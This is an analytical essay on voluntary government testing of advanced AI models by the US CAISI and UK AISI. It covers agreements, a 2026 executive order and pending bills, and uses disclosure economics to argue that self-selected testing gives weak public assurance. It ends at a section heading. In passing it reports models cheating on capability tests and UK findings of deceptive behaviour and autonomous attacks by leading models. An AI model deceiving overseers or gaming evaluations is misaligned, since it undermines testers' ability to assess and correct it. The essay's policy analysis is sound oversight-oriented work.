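# Selection effects and the limits of assurance in voluntary government testing of AI models

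## How governments test AI models when taking part is optional

Voluntary testing is government evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that the developer may legally refuse. Most government testing of advanced models in the United States and Britain works this way. A company lets a government team use its new model, often before release, and the team tries to find out whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological or chemical weapon. The company may or may not change the model in response. No national law in either country requires it to give the government access.

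CAISI, a small centre in the US Commerce Department, and UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, do most of the voluntary government testing of AI models. Both are research organisations, not regulators.

### The two institutes

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards with American industry. The centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI to develop tests and guidelines (NIST, 2024). In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The name changed again in the late summer or early autumn of 2026. On 13 August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) still used the old name in a letter to Lutnick,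 but by 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name includes President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for back doors in the latter. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, which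 makes it something of an advocate for the companies whose models it examines.

CAISI cannot force a company to submit a model for testing, and it cannot delay a release or fine a company that refuses. This hardly matters when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anybody can then download and test it. CAISI has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models on their own computers. Government staff can use these models after release as any paying customer can, but they need the developer's consent to examine one before release or with its protections switched off.

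The centre is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has far more money than CAISI but much the same legal position, since Parliament has given it no power to require access to a model or to keep one off the market. The two institutes have worked together, including on a joint pre-deployment test, done before the company releases the model to anyone outside. The British institute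 still publishes findings. In the summer of 2026 it reported deceptive behaviour and autonomous attacks by leading models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business daily Yicai.

### What a capability test consists of

A capability test measures how well a model performs a task that someone could use to cause harm. Testers begin with problems whose solutions they know. A hacking test might use a practice network with a planted flaw, where the model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden file. A chemistry test might use questions that a specialist has written and checked. Testers run the model on the problems, often giving it tools such as a command line and several attempts at each problem. They then score the results and compare them with those of an earlier model, or of people whose training they know.

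A benchmark is a fixed set of problems given to every model. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI, in partnership with CAISI, published a benchmark called DualChem to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Commercial models come with safeguards, meaning training and filters that make them refuse or block harmful requests, and these interfere with tests of what the models can do. If a model declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, testers learn that the safeguards worked but not whether the model has the knowledge. For capability tests, they therefore prefer a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing the ordinary version measures how hard the safeguards are to get around, and assessing the danger from a product on sale requires both results.

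A low score is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than a high score. If a model breaks into the practice network, there is little doubt that it has the skill, unless it cheated (a problem that CAISI's researchers have written about). If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the instructions, tools or computing time that would have brought the skill out. How much weaker a low score is as evidence depends on what the testers had to work with.

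### The terms of the American agreements

CAISI cannot require access to models, so it signs agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and described the terms. The agreements cover evaluation before public release, assessment afterwards, and research. They support information-sharing and "driving voluntary product improvements", and are meant to give the government a clear understanding of what the models can do and of the state of international competition. Testers may work in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.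 By the date of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

If product improvements are voluntary, the company decides whether a finding leads to any change. NIST said that testers had fuller access "frequently", rather than always, and did not specify for which evaluations. Forty evaluations is a respectable number for an office of CAISI's size, but it comes without a count of the models that companies built and did not submit. It therefore cannot be used to calculate coverage, the share of relevant developers and models that government actually tests. NIST also did not list among the terms any undertaking by the companies to hold a release until testing had finished, or any commitment to publish the testers' findings.

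Testers who do classified work can draw on knowledge of weapons and of foreign hackers' methods that nobody would put into a public benchmark, so their results should be better. But the public is also least likely to see those results.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A month later President Trump opened another route into government, through the security agencies. The third section of his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, 60 days to produce two things in consultation with other officials. CAISI does not appear in the text, though its parent, NIST, has a consulting role.

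One of the two is a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies were to set a threshold on it, and a model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides whether a model qualifies. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The category depends entirely on cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking but could give excellent guidance on growing pathogens.

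The other is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government to determine whether a model it is still developing counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release that model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

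The order's thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government only a few days would still comply. The period ends when the model goes to trusted partners, which may not be the day it goes on public sale, though accounts of the order often treat the two dates as the same. The government finds out whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to be covered by the order by testing it, but it can only test the model if the developer comes forward.

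Trump had declined to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May and cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PBS reported that it was not immediately clear how much the final text differed from that version, but some in the industry had expected a review period longer than 30 days.

This section of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer stops officials from using the section as the basis for a licensing scheme, but it does not ban compulsory testing. Congress could still create a licensing scheme, and the order elsewhere preserves the powers departments already have by law.

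The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that early engagement might let them influence who the trusted partners are and build credibility with national security agencies. These benefits give a large company that wants government business a reason to take part, but they are worth much less to a developer that doesn't want such business or that expects an awkward test result.

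### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies finished roughly on time. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials met representatives of more than ten companies the next day. 高 reported that some attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, which leaves some doubt about how final the framework was. The administration told the companies that it would not, for now, seek tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also confirmed that only the companies at the meeting would learn the details of the framework.

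The White House had still not released the framework's text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain, whose institute depends on the same American companies. In early November, the administration refused to give the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, key documents about the framework, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

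Some observers doubt that the scheme is really voluntary. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described it in the Yicai report as a kind of soft compliance, in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. These doubts have some merit, but even effective pressure differs from a legal duty, because a company under pressure can bargain over which model it submits and when. As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell how much the company bargained.

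### What Congress would write into law

No statute establishes CAISI, which is why a commerce secretary could rename and redirect it without asking Congress. Several bills would establish it in law, but all of them leave testing optional.

The bill that has recently moved furthest is H.R. 9363. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have the centre set up a process for companies to "enter into voluntary agreements with the Director", covering classified and unclassified evaluations. The director "may" publish an evaluation, but information that a developer supplies would not be made public unless the developer consented. No federal, state, local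 or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. The bill also denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

The confidentiality clause keeps testing optional and also restricts how state regulators can use what companies share with CAISI. For example, if a company gave CAISI documents showing that a safeguard did not work, a state regulator who learned of this through CAISI could not use the information against the company. The rationale is that companies will share more if nothing they share can be used against them. Whether the public gains depends on how much more companies share and what anyone can do with the information.

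Funding is another limit. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the current level. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill would also let the centre hire no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, and the centre would lapse five years after enactment.

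In February, a bipartisan group of U.S. senators led by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. It would have NIST and the Department of Energy offer companies "the opportunity to voluntarily test foundation models", the general-purpose models that underlie most current AI products. The centre would work from "publicly available or voluntarily provided information" and would gain no enforcement authority. If a company marked its contributions as confidential, the centre could release only aggregated figures with the names removed. An earlier version of the bill cleared the Senate commerce committee by voice vote in 2024, MeriTalk notes, but never became law.

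A broader discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came two days after the executive order. FedScoop reported that it too would put CAISI into law, with $100 million a year and a mandate to develop voluntary guidelines. These bills would write optional testing into law, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a stopgap until Congress acts.

### Assurance

For the public, the purpose of this testing is assurance, which means justified confidence by someone other than the developer that a stated claim about a model's safety is true. The definition leaves open who is confident, in what claim, and on what evidence.

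In car safety testing, all three questions have answers. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the results and shares them with the public, according to an Associated Press report on CAISI. A buyer can learn which car the agency tested and what happened to the dummy. The claim covers only that model and that kind of collision, and the evidence for it is public.

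If a company announces that a government institute tested its new model before launch, the announcement shows only that government testers had access to some version of the model for some time. The test itself can establish a stronger claim, such as that a particular version scored below a given level on a chemistry benchmark. Whether the model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon is harder to establish, because that depends on whether the benchmark resembles the real task and whether the testers got the model to perform as well as it can. Most readers will take the announcement to mean that the product is safe, but that also depends on the safeguards, every risk that nobody tested for and any change the company made afterwards.

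Who is assured matters just as much. An NSA official who has read a classified assessment may have excellent grounds for confidence, and so may the CAISI staff who ran an evaluation. A hospital manager considering buying the model has neither the score nor the method. The manager can still rely on the testers' judgment, as people rely on aircraft inspectors they have never met, but only with some reason to think that bad results would have been disclosed. The May 2026 agreements promise a clear understanding "in government" and may well deliver it, but that would not give the hospital manager any more assurance.

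### From a model to a public conclusion

At least six choices come between building a model and reaching any public conclusion about it. For example, a company may have trained a new model that its engineers already use in their own work, a practice known as internal deployment. The company decides whether to take part in government testing. If it does, it picks the model, and one that it plans to keep in-house may never come up. It also picks the version, which could be an early one or the finished product, with or without safeguards. It decides how many days the testers get and whether those days fall before or after the launch.

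Once a test produces a result, someone has to decide whether to disclose it. The government also has a say in this, and may prefer not to disclose the result for its own reasons, including secrecy. The last decision is whether to act. If CAISI's testers find that a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, they can tell the company and colleagues in other agencies, but they cannot order anyone to retrain the model or postpone the launch. Other parts of government sometimes can, using powers that Congress wrote for different purposes. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its models offline.

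## What can be inferred from a test that the developer chose to take

A developer that can refuse a test usually has some idea of how its model would do. If developers with worrying models tend to refuse, the tested models will be safer than the rest, and the results will make the market look safer than it is. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises when tested models differ systematically from untested ones. Oddly, the same selection also makes a good result more believable, as the following hypothetical example shows.

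### A hundred models

Suppose developers have built 100 models and 20 of them are dangerous, meaning they would give real help to somebody making a weapon. A government test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If every model takes the test, the test flags 16 dangerous models and passes 4. It also flags 4 safe models and passes 76. So 80 models pass, and 4 of them, or 5%, are dangerous.

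Now suppose the developers, who know their own models fairly well, choose which ones to submit. They submit 90% of the safe models but only 30% of the dangerous ones, so the testers see 72 safe models and 6 dangerous ones. On average, 68.4 of the safe models and 1.2 of the dangerous ones pass, so only 1.7% of the 69.6 models that pass are dangerous.

A customer who buys a model that passed is better off than before, because the developer's willingness to submit it is itself evidence that the model is safe. Before any test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A pass multiplies those odds by 0.21, since 20% of dangerous models pass and 95% of safe ones do. Submission multiplies them by a third, since developers submit dangerous models at a third of the rate of safe ones. The resulting odds are about 0.018, a probability of 1.7%.

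Everyone else is worse off. Developers withheld 22 models from the test, 14 of them dangerous. Together with the 1.2 dangerous models that the test missed, that leaves 15.2 dangerous models without a warning, compared with 4 when developers submitted every model.

| | Every model tested | Developers choose |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 100 | 78 |
| Models that pass | 80 | 69.6 |
| Dangerous models among the passes | 4 (5%) | 1.2 (1.7%) |
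| Dangerous models among the untested | none | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| Dangerous models without a flag | 4 | 15.2 |

So a pass can be stronger evidence about the tested model under a voluntary scheme, even though the scheme's statistics are misleading if taken to describe all models. The voluntary scheme flags 8.4 models out of 78, or 11%, whereas universal testing flags 20%. Even an official who corrected perfectly for the test's errors would infer from the 11% that about 8% of models are dangerous, when the true figure is 20%.

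Testing fewer models accounts for part of the increase in unflagged dangerous models. If developers did not know which of their models were dangerous and submitted 78% of the dangerous and the safe ones alike, testers would see the same number of models, and 7.5 dangerous ones would go unflagged. That number rises to 15.2 because developers know which models to withhold.

Developers might instead submit dangerous models more often than safe ones. The companies with the most capable models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous, may be the most eager for good relations with the government. If developers submitted 90% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones, only 5.6 dangerous models would go unflagged, but nearly 14% of the models that passed would be dangerous. We cannot tell from CAISI's tally of evaluations which pattern is closer to the truth. The example is also generous to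 the testers because it gives each model one attempt, whereas a developer might submit version after version until one passed.

### Unravelling

In the example, 14 of the 22 untested models are dangerous, so a customer who knew the figures would avoid all 22. The makers of the 8 safe models would lose business, and nearly all of them could win it back by taking the test. Once they had done so, almost every untested model would be dangerous, and customers could treat a refusal to test as strong evidence of danger. Economists call this process unravelling. All but the worst sellers disclose voluntarily because customers assume the worst of those who don't. Unravelling is the strongest theoretical argument for keeping testing voluntary, because where it works, a legal duty to test would add nothing.

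Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the argument for the hardest case, a monopolist that deals with each customer only once. In his example, a seller offers a closed box big enough for 100 apples. The seller knows how many it holds, and the customers know that the seller knows. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller writes on the box that it holds at least six apples, customers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller writes nothing, customers conclude that the box is empty. Grossman pointed readers to Paul Milgrom for a game-theoretic version of the argument.

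With several sellers, disclosure happens in steps. Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each developer knows its own score, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. If all five stay silent, customers expect the average, 60, from each of them. The developer with 100 publishes, because it can then charge for 100. Customers now expect 50 from the remaining four, so the developer with 80 publishes. They then expect 40 from the remaining three, so the developer with 60 publishes. The average of the last two is 30, so the developer with 40 publishes. The developer with 20 may stay silent, but it gains nothing by doing so, since everyone can work out its score.

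The basic result does not require a regulator, but it does require many other conditions. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the research, Dranove and Jin (2010) list eight assumptions behind it, including that quality has a single, well-defined dimension, that sellers know their own quality completely, that disclosure costs nothing, that customers will pay for any improvement, and that customers draw the rational conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. They note that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many real markets.

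### When silence stays ambiguous

Cost is the simplest obstacle. Suppose publishing a score costs each of the five developers the equivalent of 25 points in price. The developers that scored 100 and 80 still publish. The one that scored 60 stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 35, while customers expect an average of 40 from the three silent developers. The developer that scored 20 can now charge as if it had scored 40.

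Robert Verrecchia made this argument about disclosure in securities markets in 1983. Gilson's *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* explains that silence becomes a "noisy" signal once disclosure is costly, because the silent firm may be hiding bad news or only protecting something valuable. Gilson thought this mattered much less in acquisitions, where the two sides can meet and sign a confidentiality agreement. An AI developer that hands its model to a government institute is in a similar position. Confidentiality gives the developer less reason to refuse, so officials can infer more from a refusal. But because confidentiality also keeps the result from the public, the public can infer no more than before.

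Customers may also doubt whether a silent developer knows how good its model is. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed that if some sellers have no information about their own quality, sellers with bad news can stay silent and pass for them. Suppose there are ten developers. Five have the scores above, and five have never run the test, though their models are just as good on average. If the developers with 20 and 40 keep quiet, the seven silent developers' models would average about 51. The developer with 60 therefore publishes, but the two low scorers have no reason to. Fewer low scorers can hide when fewer developers are untested. If only one developer in ten lacked a result, customers would expect a silent model to score about 34, and only developers with a score of 20 would stay silent.

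*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) includes the same doubt in its model of firms that can investigate the dangers of their products. Customers think less of a product if the firm discloses nothing, but only to a limited extent, because the firm may never have investigated.

Unravelling also requires somebody to notice that a result is missing, understand what it would have shown, and refuse to give the seller the benefit of the doubt. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants usually didn't display their hygiene reports until the law made them, and that patients may still believe their own hospital is above average when it has published nothing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a monopolist some of whose customers don't know that the product might have a harmful side effect. The more such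 customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, since disclosure would alert them. If the firm can aim its disclosure at the customers who already know about the danger, it discloses more, and the others remain unaware.

Whole industries can also have a reason to withhold information. Dranove and Jin note that all cigarette manufacturers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. By advertising that its cigarettes were less harmful, the maker of the least harmful brand would have gained an advantage over its rivals but also frightened off its customers. An AI company with the second-worst score on a biological weapons test might withhold its result for a similar reason.

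### What happened in other markets

Salad dressing is a nearly ideal case for unravelling, because fat content is a single number that the manufacturer can measure, and printing it on a bottle costs little. Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, American manufacturers could choose whether to print a nutrition label. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) uses label information and supermarket scanner data from before and after labelling became mandatory. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, as the theory predicts for the top of the market, but most of the higher-fat dressings did not.

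The process stopped among the fattier dressings. Those without labels still varied widely in fat content, and when the law forced their makers to disclose it, sales of the fattest ones fell significantly. Many shoppers evidently had not assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, because if they had, the new labels should not have put them off. Shoppers also could not tell a fairly fatty unlabelled dressing from a very fatty one, and with AI models the distinction at that end of the scale is the one that matters.

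Laboratory evidence points to the same weakness in the audience. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which a sender with private information decided whether to reveal it and a receiver then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they said they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers' actions and stated beliefs suggested that many of them were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing.

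So the senders who kept quiet judged their audience correctly. The researchers limit their finding about receivers to situations without repeated feedback. People who often find out what was withheld may learn to distrust silence. Customers of AI companies have few chances to learn this way, because major models come out infrequently and a company that withholds a test result rarely publishes it later.

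American health insurance in the late 1990s is a closer parallel because it had an outside evaluator and a right to withdraw. Health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurance plans that provide care through a set network of doctors, could send standard quality scores to an accreditation body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance. The scores measured things like how many children had completed their vaccinations. A plan could let the committee see its scores but refuse to have them published, and for some years this did not endanger its accreditation.

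McCormick, Himmelstein, Woolhandler and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, followed health plans from one year to the next. They could not see the scores that plans withheld, so they used each plan's last published scores to examine which kinds of plans withdrew. Of 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 (49%) withdrew in 1998. Of 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) withdrew the year after. The researchers compared the bottom and top thirds of plans on nine combined measures, adjusting for plan type and data collection method. The odds of withdrawal were 3.6 times as high for the bottom third in the first year and 5.7 times as high in the second, though the second estimate is rather imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 17.7).

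Odds ratios overstate differences in probability when an event is common, and half the plans here withdrew. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) therefore overstated the difference when it said that low-ranked plans were three to four times more likely to stop reporting in 1998. For individual quality measures, McCormick and colleagues found that plans in the bottom third were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to withdraw that year as plans in the top third. This is still a large difference, and the quality of care also differed widely. In the 1997 group, the best third of plans had completed vaccinations for an average of 75% of their 13-year-olds, compared with 32% for the worst third.

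Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing their scores still sent them to the committee, so it could see results that the public could not. These plans had already paid to collect the data, so cost cannot explain why they stopped publishing. Newcomers largely replaced the plans that withdrew (130 plans published in 1998 but not in 1997), which made the programme look more stable than it was. As the researchers point out, the average published score could have risen while the average quality of care stayed the same or got worse. The committee had taken the better scores of the plans that published as a sign that its system was working.

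The study's authors acknowledge its limits. They used a plan's score from the year before as a stand-in for the score it withheld, though they think this makes their estimate too low if anything, since plans that improved would have gone on publishing. They also had no direct evidence of what executives were thinking. HealthDay reported that critics complained the findings rested on old data. The age of the data matters to somebody choosing a plan in 2002, by which time the committee had changed its accreditation rule, but it does little to weaken the finding that plans with poor results tended to leave when leaving carried little penalty.

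### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Some of the conditions for unravelling hold fairly well for AI. Few companies build the most capable models, and a big launch is hard to miss, so outsiders can at least ask whether the government tested the product. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that firms can prove what they have found, and suggest that a reputable independent body might attest to the results. A government institute would be a natural choice for this role if it were willing to vouch for a score publicly.

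It is much less clear that customers would punish silence. Grossman's customers buy the box of apples themselves, so they suffer if it is empty. If a model helps someone make a chemical weapon, the victims will mostly be people who never bought the model. A company that wants help with its accounts has little reason to pay more for a model that can't help make such weapons. It may even prefer a more dangerous model, since skill at finding flaws in software is useful to the software's owner as well as to a thief. Unravelling requires customers to agree on which test results are better, and here they may not.

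The history of product testing suggests what a better audience for test results would look like. Dranove and Jin recount that in 1894 the National Board of Fire Underwriters set up a bureau, the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical fittings for a fee and report on their safety. Makers of good fittings could use it to set themselves apart from inferior competitors. The insurance business backed the bureau and had a financial stake in the results because it pays for fires. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the government, which is a large customer and would have to deal with an attack. For this reason, Morrison Foerster's advice to its clients about building credibility with national security agencies makes sense.

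Officials may therefore be able to draw conclusions from silence that the public cannot. If a company has sent CAISI its last three models but doesn't send the fourth, the staff will notice and can call to ask why. They also know roughly what tests the company could have run. They have more difficulty with a model they have never heard of. Grossman's customers can infer the worst from a seller's silence because they can see the box on the counter and know from its size the most it could hold. When a developer uses a new model only inside the company, outsiders may not know the model exists, and then they can't infer anything from the absence of test results.

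With released models, the public has a different problem, which is how to interpret a developer's silence about government tests. A hospital manager who finds no mention of a test in the material that comes with a new model cannot tell whether the developer refused to take part, the government never asked, or the model did well or badly in a classified test. If the harmless explanations are common, the manager would be wrong to suspect every silent developer. In Dye's analysis, sellers with bad news could stay silent because buyers might think they had no information. Here, official secrecy also hides bad results, because a developer may be silent about a good result for the same reason.

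AI developers can also plausibly claim not to know some of what their models can do. A large company knows how well its model writes code because it has to sell the model. It is harder to determine whether the model could guide an amateur through producing a nerve agent, and some of the knowledge needed to do so is classified. A developer that has never taken a government test can honestly say that it doesn't know what the government would find. This lack of knowledge is one of the better reasons for the government to offer tests, but it also makes a refusal harder to interpret.

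Even when a company announces a test, it may disclose very little. *Test Design*, an economics article on certification, argues that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner acting for society would set a higher standard. A company that announces only that the government tested its model discloses even less than a pass/fail result, because it omits whether the model passed.

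### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

Silence is hard to interpret, but forbidding it may discourage testing, because a firm that must publish whatever it finds out may prefer not to find out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that does fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose all the findings. They trace this result to *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984, published in a journal in 1985) and *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994).

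Suppose that none of the ten developers knows its score at the start, and that five have run the test because it was cheap for them. While disclosure is voluntary, a developer that runs the test can publish a score of 60, 80 or 100. If it scores 20 or 40, it can withhold the result and be treated as if it had scored 51, like any other developer that publishes nothing. On average it will be credited with about 69, or 17 more than if it had not tested, so testing is worthwhile if its cost is equivalent to no more than 17 points.

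If disclosure were instead compulsory for any developer that has a result, silence could only mean that the developer had not run the test, and customers would pay the average, 60, for a silent model. A developer that ran the test would be paid according to its true score, which also averages 60. Developers would gain nothing on average from testing, so none would pay for it. Customers would then learn no scores, compared with three out of ten under the voluntary rule.

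The example exaggerates the effect of a duty to disclose. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm that knows how risky its product is can set its price accordingly, so information keeps some value even when the firm has to publish it. If h is the harm that a customer should expect and π(h) is the firm's profit when customers know h, then the value of finding out h under a duty to disclose is E[π(h)] − π(E[h]), the average profit across the possible levels of harm minus the profit when customers assume average harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that this value is positive but smaller than under a voluntary rule, so a duty to disclose reduces testing without eliminating it. Either rule can be better for society. The voluntary rule is better if the additional good news that firms discover and publish is worth more than the bad news they suppress, provided the extra testing does not cost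 too much.

Dranove and Jin present the result as one about costly tests, but Polinsky and Shavell describe Matthews and Postlewaite's analysis as one in which testing is free. A duty to disclose results could discourage even a free test by changing what customers believe. Without the duty, customers won't believe a firm that says it has not run a free test, so the firm may as well run it and publish the result. With the duty, silence becomes good evidence that the firm has not run the test, so a firm that fears a bad score can skip it.

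Shavell's article gives opponents of a mandate less support than the citation suggests. Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people more incentive to investigate than is socially desirable, and that compulsory disclosure is desirable for sellers, though buyers might need the freedom to keep silent. Less testing is no loss if the lost tests were only a costly way of finding good news to disclose.

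That conclusion depends on what each side knows at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, note that Shavell assumed a seller and a buyer who are equally ignorant before anyone investigates. They consider instead a homeowner who, after ten years in a house, suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. If the law makes owners show surveys to buyers, an owner with strong suspicions may not commission one, hoping that buyers will take the house for a drier one. These owners most need a survey, since the damage can be repaired. In their basic model, compulsory disclosure still does better overall than voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can do better once the model allows for repairs before the sale, because an owner who can keep a bad survey private is more willing to order one and may then fix the foundations.

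An AI developer is much more like this homeowner than like Shavell's seller. It has worked with the model for months, may suspect problems, and can retrain the model before launch. Such a developer would avoid a public test for fear of the results, but a confidential one could lead it to make repairs. This is a respectable argument for voluntary testing, but it depends on the developer making those repairs.

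Heavier penalties do not necessarily solve the problem either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages to buyers if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The modeled seller discloses less often as the damages rise or as detection becomes more likely. This may be because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset when the seller discloses nothing, which gives the seller more reason to withhold the estimate. Damages paid to buyers would be a poor fit for AI misuse in any case, because the victims are unlikely to be the buyers.

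According to Polinsky and Shavell, the discouraging effect disappears in two situations. One is strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers who know they will be fully compensated don't need information about risk, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is compulsory. Full compensation is hard to imagine for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer many times over.

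The other is a government that controls the testing as well as the disclosure. If the law requires a test, a firm cannot avoid bad news by choosing not to test. A law requiring developers to submit their models to government testers would be of this kind, so the drug company example is a much weaker objection to it than to a duty only to publish whatever a developer happens to find. But regulators can only require the tests they think of. Polinsky and Shavell observe that American rules made bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers had to test whether a mattress would resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke was poisonous.

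## Which developers and models reach government testers

In the hypothetical market of 100 models, testers saw 78. Nobody outside government can give the equivalent figure for the real market. Companies and agencies have announced agreements, so the public can tell fairly well which developers have promised access. They have disclosed much less about which models the testers received, and a developer that has signed an agreement can still withhold a model.

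### American agreements since 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first developers to sign agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with each company on 29 August 2024. The agreements were to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). That year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on two models they had tested before release. The report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in November, and the one on OpenAI's o1 in December.

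NIST announced the next public agreements on 5 May 2026, 20 months after the first, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so OpenAI and Anthropic presumably no longer work under their 2024 terms. NIST called the new arrangements "expanded" collaborations, which suggests that CAISI had already dealt with at least some of the three newcomers. The date of an agreement therefore does not reliably show when a company first let the government test its models.

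Trump's executive order followed on 2 June. OpenAI said that week it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

| Date | Developer | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Agreements on access before and after release |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Agreements with CAISI, and renegotiation of the earlier ones |
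| June 2026 | OpenAI | Promise to follow the executive order's voluntary process |
| June 2026 | Meta | Talks with the Commerce Department, but no agreement yet |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors |

### Developers without a known agreement

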